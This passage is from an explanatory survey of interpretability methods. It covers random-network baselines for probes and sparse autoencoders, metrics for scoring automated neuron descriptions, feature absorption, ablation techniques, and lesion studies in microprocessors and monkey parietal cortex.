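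With the 20 copies used, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a trained network passes the usual 5% threshold only if it beats every copy.

This removed many findings. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test did not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend. Part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers, with much smaller effects than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The third experiment probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. Its random copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. These embeddings alone held some information about location, and the full trained model clearly outperformed the random copies only in its final layers.

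The sentiment result does not show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. A review's words reveal much of its sentiment, and averaging over tokens suits that kind of evidence, so the random copies were a strong baseline. The test measures whether training made a concept easier to read, but a network could also use information that was already easy to read before training. The test also cannot separate the concept from others that accompany it. Méloux and colleagues call removing such artefacts "a very low bar".

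### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to try to tell correctly marked active tokens from wrongly marked ones.

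Features from the trained and random networks got overlapping scores in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest. A further control replaced every token's embedding with fresh noise each time the token appeared, and scores fell nearly to chance. The descriptions of features in the random networks were therefore capturing real information about which token was present. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained networks, whereas features in random networks tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

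Some readers compared the result to the dead salmon, and other researchers objected in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The main reply was that the scoring method is at fault. A feature that is active only on the word "file" is trivial to describe and predict, so an autoencoder full of such features scores very well. One commenter pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an autoencoder on a random one-layer model in 2023. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest.

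This reply is convincing, and the measurements of spread support it, but making it means accepting the paper's main point. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, not that they find nothing extra. Anyone who cites such a score as evidence of learned concepts still needs to compare it with the score from a random network.

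In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. In one baseline they fixed the features' directions at random values, and in another they did the same to the weights of the encoder, which determines how active each feature is. In a third, each direction could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction).

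On a layer of Gemma-2-2B, features from the third baseline had an average description score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. This small gap is weaker evidence against the trained autoencoder than it appears, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with 2,304 dimensions. With a fixed random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

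A different test gives stronger grounds for concern. For a concept such as a text's language or sentiment, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated examples from non-examples and measured how well it classified new text. Accuracy was 0.70 both for the fully trained autoencoder and for one with fixed random directions, while guessing gives 0.50. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match any concept by chance. This resembles the problem with the salmon, and it makes a good "sentiment" feature in a large autoencoder weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction as a unit.

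Untrained models do not always score as well as trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three recent models and repeated the search on untrained versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained and untrained versions scored 0.80 and 0.61 for Qwen, 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. An unsupervised search of the untrained models found only one candidate, in Mistral, whose tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The paper used only one random version of each model, but the gaps are large. It attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive random processing.

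Researchers also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Many features were stable, recurring in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group recurred in almost none. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones. The unstable features tended to track the surface form of the text, as the features of random networks do, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions.

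### Counts that the network no longer uses

A baseline can show that training made a concept readable, but not that the readable information affects the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, measured both readability and effect on the output in a vision transformer that counts objects. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. An extra summary token gathers information from the patches for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained the model on images of one to ten black squares and rectangles until it always counted correctly, then trained linear probes at each layer to read the count from single tokens.

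To see which tokens affected the answer, they copied a token's activation from one image's run into another's. One image contained a square and a rectangle, the other only the square. In the middle layers, copying the *square's* activation from the first run into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying it the other way changed 2 to 1. The square looks the same in both images, so its activation must have held information about the rest of the picture. Yet probes on object patches recovered the count poorly at these layers. In the final layers the situation reversed:

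| Token | Layers | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | middle | weakly | yes |
| Object patch | final | yes, over 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary token | middle | yes, about 90% accuracy | no |
| Summary token | final | yes | yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers is still moving information from the object patches to the summary token, so a change to a patch reaches the summary token, while a change to the summary token itself doesn't last. In their account, this transfer has stopped by the final layers, so the patches still hold the count but attention no longer reads it.

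The probes' weak results in the middle layers need careful interpretation, because each probe had at most 750 training images and had to name the exact total. When the researchers copied the rectangle's activation from a run with three objects into a run with only the rectangle, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The patches may therefore carry a partial signal, such as "more than one object", which a probe for exact totals would largely miss. The study covers a single small model, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images. Someone who used probe accuracy to decide where to edit this network's count would have chosen the final-layer patches, where editing has no effect, over the middle-layer patches, where it works.

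## Predicting when a component is active from a description of it

With probes and lists of top examples, a researcher finds a pattern in recorded activations and describes it. A harder test is to give a person or a language model only that description and ask them to predict the component's activations on other inputs. If the predictions are accurate, the description can serve as an account of which inputs activate the component. The test does not change the network, so it does not show what the component's activity causes.

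### Three ways to test a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues automated this test for all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with each token's activation written beside it, and wrote a short description of the neuron. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only the description to predict the activation of each token in a passage, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, but asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and then revise its descriptions raised the scores.

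Predicting a number for every token is expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses yes-or-no questions instead. In *detection*, a judge model reads the description and a passage, then decides whether the component is active in the passage. In *fuzzing*, which Heap and colleagues used on random networks, the judge decides whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the component is active. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features this way would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. However, yes-or-no answers do not show whether the description predicts how strongly the component responds.

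A third approach generates new inputs from the description and checks whether they activate the component. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this to networks that classify images. The images that most activated one neuron suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". An image generator then made new pictures for each label. The neuron was active on 26% of the beard pictures and 98% of the coat pictures, so the first label was probably wrong. Across neurons in ResNet-50, images generated from the method's descriptions activated the right neuron about 86% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for two older methods. Part of that lead may come from leaving out hard cases, because the method discards labels that fail verification and skips neurons without a clear preference.

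When a language model judge makes the predictions, its ability also affects the score. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that such scores don't separate the effects of the description, the judge and the component. A low score might mean that the description is bad, the judge misread it, or no short description would fit the component.

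### Precision, recall and correlation

A description predicts that the component will be active on the inputs that fit it and inactive on the rest. Two ratios measure the two ways this can go wrong:

precision = (inputs that fit the description and activate the component) / (inputs that fit the description)

recall = (inputs that fit the description and activate the component) / (inputs that activate the component)

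Precision is low when the component ignores many inputs that it should respond to. Recall is low when the component responds to many inputs that the description leaves out. (Researchers who treat the component as a detector of the concept use the two words the other way round.)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on pets. The last column gives the intersection over union, which is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

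| Description | Precision | Recall | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets in general, the description "animal" can get perfect recall and "dog" can get perfect precision, though both are wrong. This is a serious problem because popular tests measure only recall or only precision. Checking whether a neuron's top examples fit a description measures recall, so a description that is too broad will pass. Ji and colleagues generate pictures from a description, which measures precision, so a description that is too narrow will pass. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, penalises both errors.

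These ratios treat a component as either active or inactive. Correlation also takes account of how active it is:

r = average of (a − mean of a)(c − mean of c) / (spread of a × spread of c)

Here a is the activation on an input, c is the predicted activation (or 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not), and spread means standard deviation. A correlation of 1 means that a and c have a perfect increasing linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow both lower the correlation, but its value also depends heavily on which inputs the experimenter includes.

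### A concept in one token out of a thousand

Suppose that a concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 tokens. A unit is active on 95% of the tokens with the concept (its sensitivity) and inactive on 95% of the tokens without it (its specificity). In a million tokens of ordinary text, the counts are:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 950 | 49,950 | 50,900 |
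| Unit inactive | 50 | 949,050 | 949,100 |

The concept is present on only 950 of the 50,900 tokens that activate the unit, or 1.9%. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever the unit was active, about 98% of its alarms would be false. The unit is much more likely to activate on a token with the concept than on one without it, but tokens without the concept are so common that activating on 5% of them produces far more false alarms than true ones.

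The description scores well on several measures despite this. Its precision is 95%, because the unit is active on 950 of the 1,000 tokens that fit. Its accuracy, the share of all tokens on which the prediction is right, is also 95%, but predicting that the unit is never active would be right 94.9% of the time. On a test set where half the tokens have the concept, the correlation is 0.90. The problem is visible in the recall, the share of the unit's active tokens that fit the description, which is only 1.9%, and in the correlation on ordinary text, which is 0.13.

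Such balanced sets are useful because a small random sample would contain almost no examples of a rare concept. But experimenters can't use a balanced set to estimate how often the concept is present in practice when the unit is active, unless they correct for how rare the concept is. For the concept to be present even half the time the unit is active, the unit's specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

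### An audit of GPT-4's descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions of 300 neurons from the GPT-2 XL project, drawn from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8 (about the top 0.6%). To measure precision, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted each description, placed them in sentences and checked whether the neuron was active on them. To measure recall, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each token fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

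Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. Neurons did not activate on about a third of the words that fit their descriptions, and half of the tokens that did activate them did not fit. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions still contained some information, since their mean F1 score was 0.56, while descriptions paired with neurons at random scored zero.

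A description can score over 0.8 and still be this inaccurate because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. Each score came from ten passages, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the score suffers only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share n of all passages do, the probability of this is

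1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If "2001" occurs in 1 passage in 1,000, the test will miss the error 99.5% of the time.

Among the 300 neurons, the original score had almost no correlation with F1 (−0.1). But the comparison covers a narrow range, since every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8. The score may still separate decent descriptions from very poor ones.

Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is often just as unclear. Similar wording in "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover the ingredients of pizza, all Italian food or both. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous cases out of their tests and suggest that a programming language might be a better way to write such descriptions.

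They also tested whether the neurons played the causal role their descriptions suggested. In one kind of task, the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons carries the year, giving them the activations they have when the year is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Those chosen by descriptions about numbers did somewhat better than chance. Neurons chosen because their measured activity tracked the concept had much larger effects, though this took hundreds of neurons, and no single one was enough to change an answer.

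This is a good reason not to use the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. But they may still correctly describe what makes a neuron active, which is all that Bills and colleagues set out to do. OpenAI had warned that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unusual text, "since they are simply describing a correlation".

### Scores that don't notice wrong labels

Huang and colleagues found a blind spot in one score, and Oikarinen and colleagues used two sanity checks to look for such blind spots in 18 metrics. They started with neurons that had a known or well-fitting concept, and with labels marking the inputs that contain it. In the *missing labels* test, they deleted about half of the labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra labels* test, they roughly doubled the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes the concept too broad.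 In both tests, a usable metric should score the altered concept lower than the original.

They ran both tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by a noticeable amount for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The results for real neurons include:

| Metric | Score fell with half the labels missing | Score fell with twice the labels | Passed? |
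|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Correlation, on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Only five metrics passed: correlation, F1, intersection over union, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. Most failures came from rare concepts. When a concept was present in more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall could detect the extra labels. For rarer concepts, the extra labels barely changed the failing metrics' scores, because nearly all inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. The failing metrics are therefore weakest on sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to activate rarely.

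The two correlation rows differ only in which inputs the experimenters used. The failing version follows Bills and colleagues in mixing 25 of the most strongly activating inputs with 25 random ones. With so many strongly activating inputs, correlation behaves much like recall and does not penalize descriptions that are too broad.

Real descriptions do not go wrong by adding labels at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with genuine broader categories in place of the random extra labels, and got nearly identical results. They also used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0, correlation on all inputs averaged 0.88, against 0.66 for the top-and-random version and 0.67 for recall.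 They regard their sanity checks as a minimum. Cosine similarity, for example, passes them but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Scoring the whole range of activations

Calculating correlation properly requires someone to label a large collection of inputs, most of which don't contain the concept. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) made the labelling affordable in two ways.

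The first was to show raters more of the images that would contribute most to the correlation. To find them, the researchers used an inexpensive image model to estimate which images were likely to contain the concept. They then weighted the images to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image ten times as likely to appear as in a random sample counted one tenth as much.

The second was to allow for careless raters, who were wrong about 23% of the time. This is the same base-rate problem as before, with a person in place of the unit. If a concept is present in 5% of images, the probability that it is present in a given image is only 15% after one rater says yes, and 66% after three independent raters all say yes. The researchers calculated this probability for each image and used it instead of a majority vote.

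One study compared five methods of writing descriptions, using 100 neurons from each of two image classifiers, 180 images per neuron and three raters per image. It cost $2,160 and would otherwise have cost an estimated $90,000. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. It was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Two more recent methods that use language models did no better than simpler ones. Their descriptions tended to be too specific because the methods relied on the strongest activations, and the quality varied more from neuron to neuron.

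A correlation of 0.2 is low, but it does not mean that all the descriptions were bad. Rater errors lower the correlation, and a single concept may be a poor fit for a neuron that responds to several things. In the 2025 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, letting Linear Explanations combine several concepts raised its automatic score on one of the models only from 0.30 to 0.35. The paper also suggests that language-model methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons.

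Bricken and colleagues had already found that features are easier to describe than neurons across the full range of activations. They divided the activations of each feature and neuron into 11 bands, from barely active to maximally active. One of the researchers then rated how well a single interpretation fitted each band, without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. The rubric covered confidence, consistency and specificity. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude also predicted activations better from its descriptions of features than from its descriptions of neurons.

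The same descriptions also helped somewhat to predict a component's effect on the output. Claude used them to distinguish output tokens that a feature or neuron makes much more likely from random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence because Claude wrote the descriptions from activations alone, without seeing effects on the output.

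### A feature for Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues also studied a few features in detail, choosing concepts that a simple program can recognise. One feature responds to text in Arabic script, which people use to write Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and other languages. For a piece of text s, the program computes

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

This is positive when s is more probable in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole. Because the program identifies the script from its characters, the test doesn't rely on a second language model to interpret the description.

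Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. So even if the feature is active on every Arabic-script token, it is active on only about 3 in 10,000 other tokens, a specificity of about 99.97%. If its specificity were 95%, most of the tokens on which it is active would not be Arabic script.

The label fits strong activations much better than weak ones. Arabic script accounts for 98% of tokens when the feature's activation is above 5, but only 25% when it is barely active. That 25% is still nearly 200 times Arabic script's share of the data, but most tokens at this level are something else, so an accurate description would state a threshold as well as a concept. One possible reason for the weaker fit is that the autoencoder found a direction slightly off the ideal one, which would show up mainly in weak activations. Weak activations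 also matter less to the model's output, since in this one-layer network a feature's effect grows roughly in proportion to its activation.

The feature is not fully sensitive to Arabic script. The correlation between its activation and the program's score was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. In a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic-script feature was active in those places. Many Arabic characters also take up two tokens. The feature typically responds only to the second, while a third feature responds to the first.

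A low correlation is sometimes caused by flaws in the program. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for DNA sequences had a correlation of 0.8 with a test for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. When the two disagreed, the text was nearly always DNA that the program had rejected, for example because of a space between letters. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, had a correlation of just 0.38. They attribute this mostly to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, while the model had a separate feature for those. Anyone who didn't read the disagreements could easily have dismissed both the feature and its label.

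Other results also support the Arabic-script feature. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, and an autoencoder trained on a second model that differed only in its random starting point had a feature whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. The neuron most similar to the Arabic-script feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature is a good example partly because it is an easy case, and Bricken and colleagues say they picked features that were simple to analyse. A program can recognise Arabic script from the characters alone, but few could recognise deception, or even text about fantasy games, that way.

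### Cases that a feature misses

The gap at "al-" resembles a common failure of sparse autoencoders called *feature absorption*, which arises when one concept includes another. A token about pigs is also about a mammal, so both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature should be active. But training penalises activity, and the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by using the "pig" feature to represent both concepts and leaving the "mammal" feature inactive.

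Suppose that the network represents the two concepts as directions m and p, at right angles and of length 1, and that a token about pigs has the activations m + p. With separate features, the autoencoder needs an activation of 1 for each, for a total of 2. If the "pig" feature instead points along m + p, scaled to length 1, it can reproduce the activations by itself:

m + p = √2 × (m + p)/√2

Its activation is √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty is lower, and the reconstruction is just as good. The "mammal" feature is then active on mammals except pigs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines absorption as any case where the feature for a broader concept fails to activate on part of a narrower one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature for numbers that stops responding to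 dates and percentages once those have their own features.

The resulting gaps can be hard to guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, describes how a feature for words that start with S might be active on 95% of such words and miss an arbitrary 5%. First letters are convenient for measuring absorption because a program can check them. The experimenter finds the feature that best tracks a letter, collects the words where it fails, and checks whether other features compensate. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), other features have absorbed 3 of 10 words that start with S, so the absorption score is 30%. An earlier version of the measure missed some cases that researchers could see by inspection, so *SAEBench* also counts partial absorption and cases where several features compensate together.

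Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured missed cases without needing a description or a checkable concept. They gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write new passages with the same meaning, and recorded how often the feature was active on them, which they called its sensitivity. Many features that looked interpretable from their examples often failed to activate on the new passages. Human raters confirmed that the missed passages resembled the originals, which is evidence that the failures were not just due to poor imitations. Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew wider, across seven types of autoencoder.

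Wider autoencoders may score lower because they divide concepts more finely. A feature for punctuation in a small autoencoder can become separate features for commas, full stops and question marks in a larger one. A new passage can then look to a person just like the ones that activated a feature, yet activate a neighbouring feature instead. In that case, the feature responds consistently to something narrower than its label, and a better description would fix the mismatch. Absorption is harder to fix by rewording the description. The exceptions may have nothing in common except that other features cover them, so an accurate description of the S feature might have to list the words it misses.

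Whether a gap in a feature's coverage of a concept matters depends on how someone uses the feature. If other features respond to the missing cases, a classifier that uses all the features can still recover the concept, but a monitor that uses only the main feature will miss those cases.

Some newer systems look for such gaps while they write the description. *Automating interpretability with agents* gives a language model tools to sample passages from across a feature's activation range, find similar passages that don't activate it, and test cases near the boundary. The model scores and revises each draft, so it is more likely to find that a "numbers" feature doesn't activate on dates before anyone relies on the label.

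## Removing a component: lesions and ablations

A description that predicts when a component is active leaves open whether the network needs it. To find out, researchers remove the component and measure how far performance on some task falls:

effect of removal = score with the component − score without it

Neuroscientists remove a component by destroying tissue, which they call a lesion, or by silencing it temporarily with a drug, cold or light. Geneticists disable ("knock out") a gene for the same purpose. In a neural network the operation is called an ablation, such as fixing Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron at zero. If the score falls, the behaviour depends on the component under that method of removal, but another method can give a different answer.

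### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An experimenter who removes an activation has to put another value in its place, because later layers still need an input. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of inputs. *Resample ablation* replaces it with the value the component had on a different input.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains one difference between mean and zero ablation by splitting an attention head's output into a constant average and a part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, while zero ablation removes both. If later layers rely on the constant part, zero ablation does damage unrelated to the information the head carries about the current input.

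Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They use pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let a be the activation on the original input, a′ the activation on its partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

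λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two cases, and −1 gives the component the activation of the opposite case. Suppose that a French unit has an activation of 6 on a French sentence and 2 on its English translation:

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Mean over mostly English text | 2.5 | −0.75 |
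| Activation on the English translation | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

Here zero ablation deletes the signal for French and also pushes the unit further in the English direction than English text does. But resampling the unit's activation from another French sentence might change almost nothing.

The choice between zero and mean ablation often matters little in practice. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads that a Llama model used for mathematics. Performance on a set of school maths problems fell by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, while removing five random heads lowered it by 6%. But in a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation did not distinguish five heads linked to reasoning from five comparison heads. Removing either set lowered a small model's score on a maths competition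 from about 60 to about 50.

The methods can disagree much more when researchers test whether a few components are enough by ablating all the others. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that the three ablations gave results within seven points of one another when they removed the components important for a prediction. When they removed everything else instead, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation and 3% with resampling. Zeroing everything else also removes the components that lower the answer's score, so the score can end up higher than in the intact model. A circuit may therefore look sufficient under zero ablation because those components are missing.

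### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

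Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games. Of the 3,510 removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A neuroscientist who saw this pattern might well claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor", a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

Each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, then Donkey Kong probably needs that operation to start and the other two games do not, but a fourth game might need it too. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" is a prediction about every program the chip could run, and the experiment tested only three, each of which combines many operations.

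Jonas and Kording suggest isolating a single function, for instance by having the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. If removing a transistor broke addition but left other operations intact, we could reasonably infer that the transistor is part of the adding circuit. We could also predict that removing it would break any untested game that relies on that kind of addition.

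Isolating a function is much harder in animals. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) describes experiments in which animals had to tell rising tones from falling ones. Damage to the auditory cortex impaired them severely when both kinds of tone covered the same range of frequencies, but only mildly when the ranges partly overlapped. In the second case, the animals could answer from the first or last frequency alone, without working out the direction. An experimenter who ran only this easier version would have underestimated what the auditory cortex contributes.

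Language models allow many more comparisons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models. For each task they identified a circuit, the set of components that most affected the answers, and set its activations to zero. As a baseline, they removed random sets with the same number and types of components. They also measured how much performance on each task fell when they removed the other tasks' circuits, which is the comparison that Jonas and Kording's example shows is needed.

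When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing them usually did more damage than removing the random sets. But removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did, by an average of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method for finding circuits. The circuits overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. Someone who had tested only addition could easily have presented the shared components as part of an "addition circuit".

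Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 27 to 29 points. But different examples of the same task relied on different neurons. The task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Li and Subramani conclude that heads and blocks are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that single neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole.

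### Double dissociation

Suppose damage to area A impairs task 1 and spares task 2. Task 1 might depend specifically on A, or it might just be harder, so that any damage impairs it first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a second area, B, where damage impairs task 2 and spares task 1. This pattern, a *double dissociation*, rules out the explanation that one task is just more sensitive to damage in general.

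Two areas of the monkey brain show a nearly complete dissociation between choices made by reaching and choices made by looking. In the experiments, monkeys freely choose between two targets using either movement. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* notes that silencing the parietal reach region affected only choices made with the hand. LIP, a neighbouring area involved in eye movements, is largely but not completely specialised, which is typical of dissociations in brains.

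Even a complete double dissociation can occur without separate modules. In the microprocessor, removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, yet the chip has no module for either game. This pattern shows that the games depend differently on the two transistors. It does not show what operation either transistor performs, or that the games rely on separate systems, since they may share nearly everything else.

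A failure to find a dissociation is also hard to interpret. If two tasks use different directions in the activity of the same MLP block, removing the block damages both, even though their mechanisms differ. Li and Subramani suggest that this kind of superposition may be one reason their coarser circuits were so unspecific.

### Silencing area LIP

Activity in LIP is a well-known correlate of decision-making. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates et al., 2016) tested whether decisions depend on that activity. Monkeys judged which way a noisy pattern was moving and answered by looking at one of two targets. LIP firing rates gradually rose or fell while the animal watched, more steeply when the motion was stronger, as expected of neurons that add up evidence. Neurons in area MT, which processes visual motion, responded to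 the motion itself.

The researchers used choice probability to compare how closely the two areas tracked decisions. It measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same, and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.70 in LIP and only 0.54 in MT.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that the cells had stopped firing. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. In another task, where the monkeys chose freely between two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them pick the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. LIP's activity best predicted the monkeys' decisions about motion, but silencing it seemed to affect those decisions less than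 silencing MT did.

Katz and colleagues considered whether other areas had compensated for the silenced one, but found no sign of gradual compensation within or across sessions. In six further experiments they placed both targets on the side served by the silenced area, to limit the other hemisphere's contribution, and performance still did not clearly change.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues did find an effect in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and concentrated on the earliest trials. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. The bias usually faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received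 muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity", meaning that LIP normally contributes to the decision but the animal can learn to do without it.

This probably explains much of the earlier result, but some doubt remains because the two groups also used different displays and Katz's group had looked for changes within sessions. The later study also does not confirm that LIP adds up evidence, because the monkeys mainly became biased against one side, with no consistent loss of sensitivity. This bias resembles the mild neglect of one side of space that can follow parietal damage.

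### Silencing and lesions in songbirds

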